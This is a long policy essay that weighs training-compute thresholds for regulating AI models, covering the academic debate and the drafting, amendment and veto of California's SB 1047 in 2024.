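Gupta and colleagues also report that in under a year the accuracy of one family of image classifiers rose from 81.8 to 84.4 percent, while the operations needed to run a finished model on one image fell by 42 percent, from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. The law counts the operations used in training, which takes many orders of magnitude more. Training would also take fewer operations if the number of training images stayed the same, but the 42 percent figure doesn't measure that reduction.

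The point Anderljung and colleagues made in 2023 still holds, that a fixed line lets through more capable models as time passes. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling compute about every nine months would. At that rate, after two and a half years a run of 10^25 operations can produce a model as capable as one that once took 10^26.

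Heim and Koessler reply that this is ordinary progress, not evasion, and that a regulator can lower the threshold as methods improve. Hooker calls the relationship between compute and performance "rapidly changing", whereas Heim and Koessler expect it to shift gradually. Two and a half years fits both descriptions, because it is long compared with the time between generations of models but short for a legislature. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Their reply therefore depends on officials being able to change the threshold without a new law, which both Biden's order and the AI Act allowed.

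### Gains that the count leaves out

A second set of objections concerns ways to improve a model other than using more training compute. Some of these apply before or during training. Developers who remove duplicate documents or weak examples can train on less text without losing performance, which lowers the FLOP count. In distillation, a large model writes training text for a small one, and the small model's total need not include the compute used to train the large one.

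Developers can also make a model more capable after training without adding much to its training compute. They can have it reason step by step, run it many times and keep the best answer, connect it to a search engine, or let it read far more text at once. Hooker points out that Google's Gemini could take in whole books with a question, so a user could give it sensitive biological data that was not in its training data.

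Heim and Koessler accept that such techniques matter, but answer that the techniques are available to everyone and that some work better on larger models, so a small model is unlikely to overtake models several generations ahead. This seems a good reply to the worry that the wrong models will be in front, because if every model improves, the largest will probably still lead. It is weaker against the worry that a model will reach some fixed level of danger, such as the ability to write a working cyberattack. Heim and Koessler also suggest that regulators set the line about ten times lower to allow for techniques not yet invented. But both sides cite the estimate that existing techniques can be worth up to twenty times more training compute, which exceeds both that margin and the gap between the American and European lines.

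Pistillo and colleagues give the best answer to the objection about distillation, though they are discussing cheaper training in general. The most expensive models reach a new ability first, so governments and companies can study them and prepare defences before the ability spreads. This helps only if the gap is long enough to prepare in, and even on this argument the small models that follow will fall below the threshold.

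Hooker adds that compute has no connection with how safely a model behaves. The law treats two models with the same total compute alike, even if only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. This seems acceptable for a filter, since the tests that follow can tell the models apart. The safer model is also worth examining, because anyone who has its weights can cheaply train the refusals away.

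Hooker's longest-range objection is that a new design could upset every known relationship between scale and performance, as deep neural networks did after 2012. She thinks such a design is likely, because today's networks learn wastefully. Training shows them every example the same number of times and minimises their average error. They learn common patterns early, and very large increases in size mostly improve their grasp of rare ones. A defender of thresholds could reply that instructions for producing a nerve agent are rare in ordinary text, so if size mainly adds rare knowledge, large models are a sensible place to look for it. Hooker notes that larger models memorise more rare material, which makes leaks of private data more likely. But she says such effects already appear in models far below 10^25, which doesn't support drawing the line at 10^25 or 10^26 in particular.

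### Which operations belong to which model

Hooker warns that a badly specified count invites manipulation, and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. One of her examples is the mixture-of-experts model, which sends different inputs to different parts of the network. The rules don't specify whether the total covers every part or only those active at one time. She recommends counting every part. On a plain reading, the order already did this, since it referred to the computing power used to train the model.

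Other cases are harder. Companies often train several models separately and average their answers, and it is unclear whether to count each model's computation separately or add it together. A product may pass a request through a chain of individually weak models whose combined computation exceeds the threshold. AI agents raise a similar question when they call on tools and other agents. And when one developer publishes a partly refined model and another continues refining it, each may have used less computation than the threshold.

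Heim and Koessler think the fine points of counting hardly matter, and they leave it to regulators to define where a model stops and a wider system begins. They also rate compute as hard to circumvent. That is true of a company that uses less compute with the same methods, but not of one that moves the work to where nobody counts it, such as into a set of smaller models that answer together.

A single line also treats different kinds of model unequally. Hooker notes that a model needs more compute for each language it covers, so a general threshold could fall hardest on developers who serve many languages, while models for code or biology need less. She argues that the order's separate 10^23 line for biology worked poorly. The protein model xTrimoPGLM was already over it by a factor of six, and many others were within a factor of ten, without seeming much more dangerous than their predecessors.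 The line applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so developers could easily avoid it by keeping such sequences under half of the training data. Galactica-120B already had some ability with biological sequences, although most of its training data was not biological.

The two sides were close on the biological threshold. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether one made sense at all. Researchers knew little about how biological models improve with scale, and specialised tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a low threshold would cover many laboratories.

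### The same ignorance, two conclusions

Hooker argues that setting a threshold requires knowing which risks appear at which scale, and that such predictions have a poor record. Results on practical tasks are often irregular, and a typical scaling law rests on fewer than a hundred models because each data point is expensive. Legislatures also need the hardest kind of forecast, one that extends several orders of magnitude beyond existing models and holds for years. She allows exceptions such as code generation, which has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. So she advises governments to specify the risks and the period they care about, which would give researchers something definite to forecast.

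The known cases of sudden improvement don't support a threshold of 10^26 either. Pistillo and colleagues report that arithmetic ability appeared in the GPT-3 family at around 2 × 10^22 operations, 5,000 times lower, and that other skills improved suddenly at different scales in other models.

Like Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that nobody can say what a model larger than any before it will do, but they see this as a reason for officials to know about it early. Hooker is right that nobody could have justified 10^26 as the point where danger begins. But setting a threshold just above the largest models so far required only a list of those models, and such lists existed.

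She can also fairly reply that a small model trained by a new method is untried too, and that counting operations will never flag it. The threshold's defenders can only say that there are too many small models to inspect and that most are "highly unlikely" to cause large-scale harm. That was a reasonable bet in 2024, but it meant that the case for the threshold depended on assumptions about small models as well as large ones.

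### A line above every deployed model

Hooker argues that the American threshold can't have been meant to check the models then in use, since none of them met it. She writes that the line rested on the "belief that future levels of compute will introduce unforeseen new risks", and she calls this precautionary policy.

This is correct as a description, and Heim and Koessler say nearly the same. They write that regulators place duties on these models because the models might be dangerous, without being sure that they are. Regulators had little choice, since nobody can find harm in a model that doesn't exist yet. If they had to find harm first, they could not set any line above the frontier.

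Heim and Koessler also say that a regulator who chooses 10^26 should do so because it believes that no current model has worrying abilities, even with refinements after training. In 2024 this belief was the more disputable part of the case for 10^26. Gupta and colleagues thought that some of the largest existing models were already capable enough for harmful uses, though every model they listed was below the American threshold. Hooker points to toxic text, harmful associations and leaked personal data, which researchers had documented in much smaller models and which tend to get worse with size. She worries that governments with very few technical staff would devote them to hypothetical models.

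The defenders answered that other rules should deal with those harms, whatever the size of the model. In Europe, the AI Act contains such rules. The United States had no comparable statute, so the system they described didn't exist there. Still, reading reports from a few companies would probably not have occupied many officials.

Hooker asks governments to state which future risks justify the line, invite technical reports from a range of experts, and rely on scientific consensus if they want a fixed number. Biden's order did part of this by naming three dangerous abilities, but it didn't connect any of them with 10^26. One precedent she cites is a 1980 US Supreme Court decision about benzene, which causes leukaemia. The court threw out a stricter limit on workers' exposure because the government had not first found that the old limit left them at significant risk. The stricter limit would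 have cost employers hundreds of millions of dollars. A duty to report is a much lighter burden, and the reports are one of the few ways a government could collect the evidence she wants it to have.

### Moving lines, an index, and data

Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically. The US government raises the exemption limit for consumer credit each year with consumer prices, and the EU sets its poverty line at 60 percent of median income. Similarly, she suggests, auditors could examine the top 5 to 10 percent of the models released each year. An index would rank the models by compute and other measures, which might include tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and a general measure of answer quality. Officials could compare biological models with other biological models. There would always be some models to audit, including ones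 already in use, and the new government safety institutes would get regular practice.

The scheme has drawbacks that she doesn't discuss. A ranking would put some models in the top tenth even in a year when every model was harmless. The number of audits would also depend on how many models people release. Auditing 5 percent would mean 10 audits if there were 200 models and 1,000 if there were 20,000, and anyone could add to the total by uploading slightly altered copies of an existing model. The most serious problem is that a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on test results and on what its rivals released. Heim and Koessler insist that a first filter must be something people can measure easily and early, so they would use compute first and tests afterward, whereas she would combine the two.

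Heim and Koessler describe a moving line of their own, set at the compute of the largest existing model or a tenth of it, which regulators could override. This keeps the simplicity of counting compute, but a regulator would need to announce the figure because companies often keep their totals secret. They also point out that better algorithms change what a model at a fixed line can do, while cheaper chips only change who can afford to build it. A regulator who raises the line to spare those new developers therefore accepts more risk in order to reduce the regulatory burden. The AI Act requires the Commission to take both algorithms and hardware into account, and they suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding.

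Gupta and colleagues want to shift attention from models to data. They say a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. They suppose that a model needs a certain size to become fluent in a subject, and that beyond that size, data quality limits it more than scale does. Existing laws cover much of the worst material, such as child abuse images, classified documents and personal information, so governments could require developers to keep it out of training without inventing a new category of model. They also want standard documentation for datasets.

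Filtering the training data would help with secrets that a model might repeat. The paper also describes a harder problem, which it calls derivation. Given beginners' textbooks in physics and chemistry, a capable model might work out how to build a toy rocket that neither book describes. No filter can remove dangerous knowledge that a model assembles from harmless parts, and users can supply new documents after release. The paper says that derivation may be the greater concern and that nobody knows how far current models can go. The proposal would also be hard to use in place of a compute threshold, because there is no standard way to measure the quality of data, and an official would have to inspect the training set, which isn't necessary when counting operations.

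### "Arbitrary" and "embedded"

Critics often conflate the complaint that 10^26 is arbitrary with the complaint that it writes a theory of AI progress into law, but neither implies the other. A government could arbitrarily choose a threshold for a quantity that everyone agrees measures danger, or carefully derive one from a false theory.

Gupta and colleagues call 10^26 "an arbitrary FLOPs threshold" and say that such figures have "no basis in outcomes or technical reality". The natural reply is that speed limits are arbitrary too. That fully answers anyone who asks why a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP has to be reported and one trained with 0.9 × 10^26 does not.

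Hooker says no government has justified choosing 10^26 over a smaller or larger number, and Europe and America chose figures a factor of ten apart. The comparison with speed limits can explain an arbitrary difference of a few percent, but not the choice of order of magnitude. A town has good grounds for choosing a limit of 50 kilometres an hour over 500, because it has crash records and knows roughly what each speed does to a pedestrian. Hooker also suspects that the American figures had a great deal of "signaling power", a phrase she takes from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and that they probably shaped the European debate. Of the seven papers, bills and laws that Gupta and colleagues compared, five used 10^26 in some form.

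A government's purpose can explain why it chooses one order of magnitude over another. Heim and Koessler point out that a government had three options in mid-2024. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would catch only models trained with more compute than any yet released, 10^25 would add the best models of the time, and 10^24 would leave a wide margin of safety but burden many harmless developers. A government that wants early sight of unprecedented models should choose 10^26, and one that wants to verify what companies say about their existing models should choose 10^25. So there was a reason for 10^26, even though the executive order never stated it. But once several companies had passed 10^26, the same purpose would require a higher threshold, and keeping the old one would need a new justification.

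The speed-limit reply doesn't answer the complaint about an embedded theory. It works only because everybody accepts that faster cars do more damage, and whether more compute makes AI more dangerous is the question in dispute. Hooker herself uses speed limits as an example of a fixed line that works. She explains that fixed lines suit quantities with a stable, bell-shaped distribution, such as birth weight, whereas the compute of AI models is heavily skewed and keeps changing. The bell curve seems irrelevant, since she also lists the legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol as a success, and most drivers have no alcohol in their blood. That limit works because a given amount of alcohol impairs driving about as much this year as it did last year. Her better argument is that the effect of a given amount of compute changes over time.

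So the threshold does rest on a theory, though a more modest one than Branwen's, that new abilities are still most likely to appear in the largest training runs. The alternatives also rest on assumptions. Hooker's index is based on the assumption that the models ranked highest among their peers are most worth auditing, and Gupta and colleagues assume that a model's training data matters more than its size. Even a direct test of dangerous abilities depends on the testers having thought of the right dangers.

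The consequences of a mistaken reporting threshold matter more than whether a theory supports it. For developers, a mistake means little more than unnecessary paperwork. It is more serious for the government, which will have been watching the wrong models and will receive no reports on models below the threshold that could reveal the error.

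## The fight over SB 1047's covered models, February to August 2024

On 7 February 2024, just over three months after Biden signed his executive order, California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The bill used the order's 10^26 threshold in defining "covered models", but it imposed heavier duties. Biden had only required companies to report on their largest models. SB 1047 would require developers to write a safety protocol, test the model, be able to shut it down, and hold it back if there was an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. A developer who broke the rules could face a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding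 labour, and up to 30 percent for a later violation.

Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb is that a crude proxy, such as training compute, should trigger only light duties. SB 1047 used training compute to trigger much heavier ones, which helps explain why people fought so hard over the definition of a covered model.

### Operations, or performance to match

Wiener's first version of the bill set a compute threshold and a rough capability threshold, and covered any model that met either. A model met the first if it was trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in 2024". It met the second if it "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the usual benchmarks, or if it fell short on one benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

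The White House never explained why it chose 10^26, but Wiener's explanation for using it appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis of the bill (2024). He wrote that a model's average performance is predictably related to the compute used to train it, though its performance on any one task is less predictable. The largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations, and safety tests suggested that they weren't yet hazardous but showed "warning signs" that much larger ones might be. He concluded that it was "prudent and reasonable" to test models beyond 10^26 before release.

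Like Heim and Koessler, Wiener claimed only that such models might be dangerous. Much of his argument depends on the warning signs, because without them it would apply equally to any model larger than the last one. The committee's analysis doesn't identify the tests that found those signs.

The clause on similar performance was meant to keep the threshold from going out of date. By March Wiener had reworded it to cover any model trained with enough compute to be expected to match or beat one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The date tied the standard to the performance that much compute could produce with that year's methods. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Pistillo and colleagues cite, a developer could reach the same performance by the end of 2026 with about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and the bill would have covered its model. The amount of compute needed for coverage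 would have fallen automatically, much as Anderljung and colleagues had wanted. In effect, Wiener had adopted the measure that Heim and Koessler call effective compute, which they advise regulators not to use yet.

The clause was hard to apply. No one had released a model known to have used 10^26 operations, so there were no benchmark scores to compare with. The committee's staff asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, and Wiener promised to make the definition clearer. The bill also required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, but under this clause the companies could not have known how much was enough.

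A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the definition gave developers little certainty and that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also objected that "equating model size to risk" made the bill both too broad and too narrow, since small models could be far more dangerous than large ones. Wiener could not satisfy all of these complaints together, because the performance clause he used to address obsolescence was also the main source of the uncertainty.

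### "Or" becomes "and"

The California Legislature's amended text of 5 June (2024) removed the performance clause. It defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, where that computing power would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably assessed by the developer. The dollar threshold would rise with inflation from 2026.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024) that "the big change that severely weakens SB 1047" was covering only models that met both tests, when the old wording had covered models that met either one.

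The effect of the $100 million test in 2024 depends on how one counts operations. At the prices Clark used in March, 10^26 operations cost $69 million in 8-bit arithmetic, so a run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to reach $100 million. In 16-bit arithmetic they cost about $139 million, so the test would have changed nothing at first. If computing kept getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the $100 million threshold would rise to between 1.4 and 2.8 × 10^26 operations by the end of 2026. Under the clause that Wiener deleted, the threshold would have fallen to about 1.6 × 10^25 by then, roughly nine to eighteen times lower.

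The amendment, which made a training cost of more than $100 million a condition of coverage, addressed two objections. It removed the vague benchmark test, and it answered the fear, which Ng had raised about the executive order, that ordinary companies would cross the threshold as chips improved. Wiener had promised from the start to spare small companies. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, had estimated that a system at the threshold "would cost over $100,000,000 to train" and said that the duties would not apply to start-ups with less potent models.

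The 5 June amendment kept the premise that larger models are more likely to be dangerous and added a second consideration, whether the developer could afford the bill's duties. A model that matched a 10^26 FLOP model at a tenth of the cost would be just as dangerous, but the amended bill would not have covered it.

### A figure that an agency could change

Later in June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of the bill (2024), proposed letting a new state body reset the compute threshold from 2027. The committee's staff gave reasons to either lower or raise it. They thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe, but that as data and designs improved, a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to do so. They also wrote that models at 10^26 "may end up being completely harmless". In five years there might be models of 10^27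 to 10^29 operations, and testing everything above 10^26 could overwhelm the regulator.

Any new threshold the agency set had to reflect technical developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and had to pick out the models that "pose the greatest risk of enabling critical harms". If the agency did nothing, the threshold would stay at 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's final text (2024) gave this job to the existing Government Operations Agency, whose regulations needed approval from a nine-member board.

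The agency could change the compute threshold but not the $100 million floor, so in practice it could only raise the threshold. A run of 10^25 operations cost perhaps $7 million to $14 million in 2024. Lowering the threshold to that level would have covered almost no new models, because a model trained with that much compute would still have fallen below the floor. The committee's staff recognized part of this problem, noting that the legislature might have to act if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million while such models proved dangerous. The legislature might also have had to act to cover a dangerous model at 10^25, the example the staff had given as a reason for letting the agency change the threshold.

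This amendment addressed the complaint that any fixed threshold goes out of date. It also made the link between scale and danger provisional, because officials would now have to justify the threshold with evidence of risk.

In the same round, though, the committee removed an exemption that had softened that link. The exemption let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying that its covered model had no hazardous abilities, for example by showing that it would perform no better than an uncovered model that plainly lacked them. The industry coalition complained that developers had to decide before training, when there was nothing to test. The staff agreed that this was confusing and gave a broader reason for dropping the exemption. The bill, they wrote, was "predicated on the notion" that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so it made little sense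 to exempt some of them entirely.

That sentence is the best evidence in the bill's history for the charge that the 10^26 threshold put into law the theory that scale makes AI dangerous. But the same staff had just conceded that models of that size might be harmless. In practice, "inherently risky" seems to have meant "worth checking", since the bill now required every covered developer to assess its model but left the developer free to release it if the assessment found no unreasonable risk.

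### Fine-tuning and who answers for the result

Legislators also had to decide who was responsible when one company trained a model and another altered it. The February version treated an altered copy as a derivative of the original, however much further training it had received. The June text counted a copy as a new model once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed amount, so that a model made by fine-tuning a covered model was itself covered if the extra training took "equal to or greater than three times 10^25" operations. The two thresholds are equal when the original took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and for larger originals the fixed amount makes the fine-tuner responsible after less additional training.

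The committee's staff doubted that the original developer could carry this responsibility. According to a leak, GPT-4's initial training used 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI claimed that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at about 200,000 tokens. On those figures, someone can noticeably change a model with one 65-millionth of its original training data. Yet the original developer would be responsible for everything done to the model with up to nearly a third of its original compute. The staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

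Those figures make the idea that compute indicates danger look weakest for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning threshold divided responsibility between companies, and it's easier to defend for that purpose, because a company that spends tens of millions of dollars altering a model has made something largely its own.

The August amendments added a dollar floor here as well, so the extra training also had to cost more than $10 million. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that the floor was permanent, that no agency could change it, and that it was meant to protect developers of open models. People who download an open model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had, so only their own spending would count. He expected ordinary legal standards to stop people from splitting a training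 run between them to stay under $10 million. The change came amid widespread fears that the bill would discourage open development, Platformer reported in *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

At 2024 prices the new $10 million floor added little, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost at least $21 million. It would matter if chips became cheaper or an agency lowered the compute threshold. The final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative, for which the original developer is responsible, only if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a new model nor a derivative, unless it fell under another heading, such as a copy combined with other software. This was probably a drafting mistake, because the committee had been worried about small changes.

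| 2024 version | What made a model covered | Objection it met | Effect on the premise that scale marks danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | That the number would go out of date | Scale stood in for performance |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Vague benchmarks; start-ups crossing the line | Kept, but only for costly models |
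| 20 June | The same, with an agency free to reset the compute figure from 2027; fine-tuning from 3 × 10^25 | Any fixed figure will be wrong in time | Made provisional, though the exemption for harmless models went |
| August | The same, with a $10 million floor for fine-tuning | Harm to open models | Unchanged |

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate agreed to the final text the next day.

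### What the opponents objected to

Several of the best-known opponents objected to any regulation of models, whatever the threshold. Andrew Ng argued in his newsletter, *The Batch*, in June that safety is a property of applications. He compared models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb and can't be made safe for every use. In 2015 he had already compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that regulating basic technology would put an end to innovation. He thought the existential risk behind such bills was an illusion that a few think tanks had promoted.

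Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research laboratory Answer.AI, made a more detailed version of this case in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). A model's weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody builds it into a system people use. Howard wanted the law to regulate the deployment of systems but not the release of models, because a rule on release would in practice stop developers from publishing large ones. In April, when the bill still contained the performance clause, he objected that its definition of a covered model was too broad and could include open models that posed little risk.

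Unlike Ng and LeCun, Howard accepted in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that AI might become powerful enough to threaten catastrophe. He argued that in that case tight controls could make things worse by leaving a few companies and governments with a dangerous amount of power.

Other opponents attacked the threshold itself. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* in August that the bill set an "arbitrary threshold" and ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes. She warned that academic models, then well below the line, would cross it if the public sector invested properly in AI. That objection seems weak, at least after June, since a university would have had to spend more than $100 million on a single training run, and could then presumably have afforded to test the result. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of the venture capital firm Andreessen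 Horowitz, complained in a letter to Wiener of "arbitrary and shifting thresholds" that would burden start-ups. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had argued in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill people was a category error.

Two trade groups opposed the bill for conflicting reasons. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition said that a size threshold missed "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, dismissed the whole matter as "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The coalition's objection implies that a better bill would cover more models, while Chamber of Progress saw little risk to address. Senate Judiciary Committee staff responded only to Chamber of Progress, pointing out that leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement ranking the risk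 of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. In an August letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models and that a state law could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. He did not object to the size of the threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the extinction statement. He told the US Senate in 2023 that a compute threshold was the easiest way to decide which models should need a licence, but that he preferred a capability threshold because it was more accurate.

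In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta vice president Rob Sherman predicted that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe" and endanger the open models that start-ups and small businesses rely on.

Sherman's argument may help explain why the $100 million floor didn't end the opposition. If opponents had mainly feared that the law would reach small companies, the floor should have won some of them over in June, but Li, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI all wrote against the bill two months later. A start-up that builds on a large open model has something to lose even if the law never applies to it, because the company that trained the model might stop publishing. Raising or lowering the threshold can't remove that risk so long as the largest open models remain above it. Another possible explanation is that fear for start-ups was never the opponents'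 real reason. Ramaswamy's word "shifting" may also refer to the agency's power over the compute figure, which lawmakers had added to answer the complaint that the number was rigid.

### What the supporters defended

The scientists who backed the bill mostly talked about danger and left the 10^26 FLOP threshold to others. Geoffrey Hinton, whose early work underlies modern neural networks, said that the risks were "very real" and that he wanted "legislation with real teeth". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, said that systems "beyond a certain level of capability" can threaten public safety. His wording describes a capability threshold, but the bill used compute. He most likely endorsed it because he considered compute a practical stand-in for capability.

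Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Its sister organisation, where Calvin worked, was also worried about extinction, but it defended the threshold mostly by pointing to the developers who were exempt. The campaign's page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said the duties would fall on "an extremely small set of AI developers" making models that cost more than $100 million. The Assembly committee's staff made the same case, calling the bill "not onerous".

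Mowshowitz was the supporter most openly unhappy with the definition. He has put the chance that AI ends in disaster at around 60 percent, and he wanted a definition that would keep up as methods improved. He thought the June text was too narrow, while Howard had thought the spring text was too broad.

In July Anthropic told Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. It objected mainly to penalties before any harm had occurred and to the creation of a new regulator, not to the compute threshold or the dollar floor. According to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, the company contributed to the August changes, and Wiener said that he had met its core concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had also signed the extinction statement, then wrote to the governor that the new version's benefits probably outweighed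 its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

Some early supporters hardly mentioned danger. Evan Conrad, founder of a company that sells computing time, told Wiener's office that the bill seemed "good, reasonable policy" and praised its help for academics and start-ups. Eric Ries, author of *The Lean Startup*, wanted large laboratories to take "basic precautions, without burdening the smaller companies".

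### Views of the number beside views of danger

| Speaker | Position on the bill | On the number | On catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener | Author | A prudent point to begin testing; spares start-ups | Future models could pose serious dangers |
| Geoffrey Hinton | For | Not his subject | Very real |
| Yoshua Bengio | For | Spoke of a level of capability | Meaningful, beyond that level |
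| Dan Hendrycks | For | His organisation's sister group stressed how few it covered | On a par with pandemics and nuclear war |
| Mowshowitz | For | Too narrow after June | More likely than not |
| Anthropic | Conditional, then mildly for | Not its objection | Its chief executive signed the extinction statement |
| Eric Ries | For, in February | Good because it spares small firms | Spoke only of basic precautions |
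| OpenAI | Against | Not its objection; Altman had preferred capability | Its chief executive signed the extinction statement |
| Jeremy Howard | Against | Too broad in April; wrong to regulate release | Possible, and central control could make it worse |
| Chamber of Commerce coalition | Against | Confuses size with risk | Small models can be dangerous |
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | Arbitrary | Stressed bias and deepfakes instead |
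| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Arbitrary and shifting | A category error, for Andreessen |
| Andrew Ng | Against | No line on models would do | Remote |
| Yann LeCun | Against | No line on models would do | An illusion |

Views of the bill followed views of danger fairly closely. Of the seven participants who took catastrophe most seriously (Wiener, Hinton, Bengio, Hendrycks, Mowshowitz, Anthropic and OpenAI), only OpenAI opposed the final version. Ng, LeCun and Andreessen's firm, who dismissed catastrophe, all opposed it. The table covers prominent participants in a political fight, not a representative sample, so the pattern may be weaker among AI researchers generally.

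Only Li and Andreessen Horowitz called the threshold arbitrary, and of the two, only the firm had a founder on record dismissing catastrophe. Ng and LeCun would have objected to a threshold of 10^28 too. Nobody in the table who feared catastrophe argued that danger starts at 10^26, and several of them said nothing about the number. Wiener revised the definition of a covered model repeatedly, but hardly anyone changed sides over it. The one clear shift, Anthropic's, followed amendments about enforcement.

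So most of these people were probably not divided over the number. Ng and LeCun rejected the idea of regulating models rather than their uses. Howard and Meta were worried about who would be able to publish and use large models, and OpenAI was worried about which government would make the rules. Proving exactly how capability grows with compute would not resolve any of these disagreements.

There are few exceptions. Howard came closest to both fearing catastrophe and rejecting the threshold, and he rejected it because of his views on what would make a catastrophe worse. Altman and Bengio took the danger seriously and described it in terms of capability, but neither treated the bill's use of compute as a reason to oppose it. Mowshowitz disliked the final threshold but supported the bill.

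It is harder to find anyone who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk but accepted the threshold because it left small developers alone. Ries comes closest, but he didn't say he doubted the risk; he just gave a different reason for accepting the threshold. He was also speaking of the February version, two months before Howard, with whom he had founded Answer.AI, criticised the definition of covered models as too broad.

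## From Newsom's veto to SB 53, September 2024 to September 2025

### What the governor objected to

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a month after the legislature passed it. In his message to the state Senate, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. On the definition of a covered model, he wrote that the "key to the debate" was whether to base regulation on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or to evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of those figures.

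Knowing a model's risk is more useful than knowing its cost, but Wiener had used computation because a developer can calculate it in advance, before there is a model to test. Newsom didn't mention this difficulty or say how an official would evaluate the risks of a model that didn't exist yet.

Newsom wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more dangerous. A legislator who agreed that the law covered too few models could have lowered the compute threshold, removed the $100 million floor, or added a lower threshold for biological models, as Biden had done. But any of those changes would have put duties on more companies, and in the same passage Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation.

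Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This objection applies to any computation threshold, whatever the figure. A small model might help run an electrical grid while a large one answers customer-service questions, and a law based on uses would cover the first but not the second.

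The complaint about small models weakens claim 1 of the four behind a compute threshold, that capability comes with compute. The complaint about uses weakens claim 2, that danger comes with capability. A person could accept either complaint without the other. Acting on the first would extend the law to small models, while acting on the second would exempt large models doing harmless work.

Newsom's complaint about uses fits SB 1047 badly. Wiener was worried about weapons and cyberattacks, and a person who wants to make a nerve agent is not deploying a model in a high-risk sector that an inspector could visit. The bill also put its duties on developers and on companies that sell computing power, so a shop that used a chatbot had none. A stronger objection would have been that developers had to carry the duties even when their large models were plainly harmless, which was true after the Assembly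 committee removed the exemption for such models in June.

Newsom explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and severe consequences for bad actors. His last criticism was that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Hooker had made much the same point about thresholds in general. The criticism was reasonable for SB 1047, because Wiener's case for 10^26 relied on warning signs from safety tests that the Senate committee's analysis didn't identify. But Newsom had no trajectory analysis either. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was still writing and to risk studies that his own agencies hadn't finished.

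### Would a lower line have saved the bill?

In the press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener summed up the veto message as a complaint that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the governor's views while there was still time to change the text. The two criticisms in his summary are not strictly contradictory, since a law can cover the wrong things and miss the right ones. His point about timing is stronger, because the legislature had rewritten the definition of a covered model several times in six months and could have widened it again.

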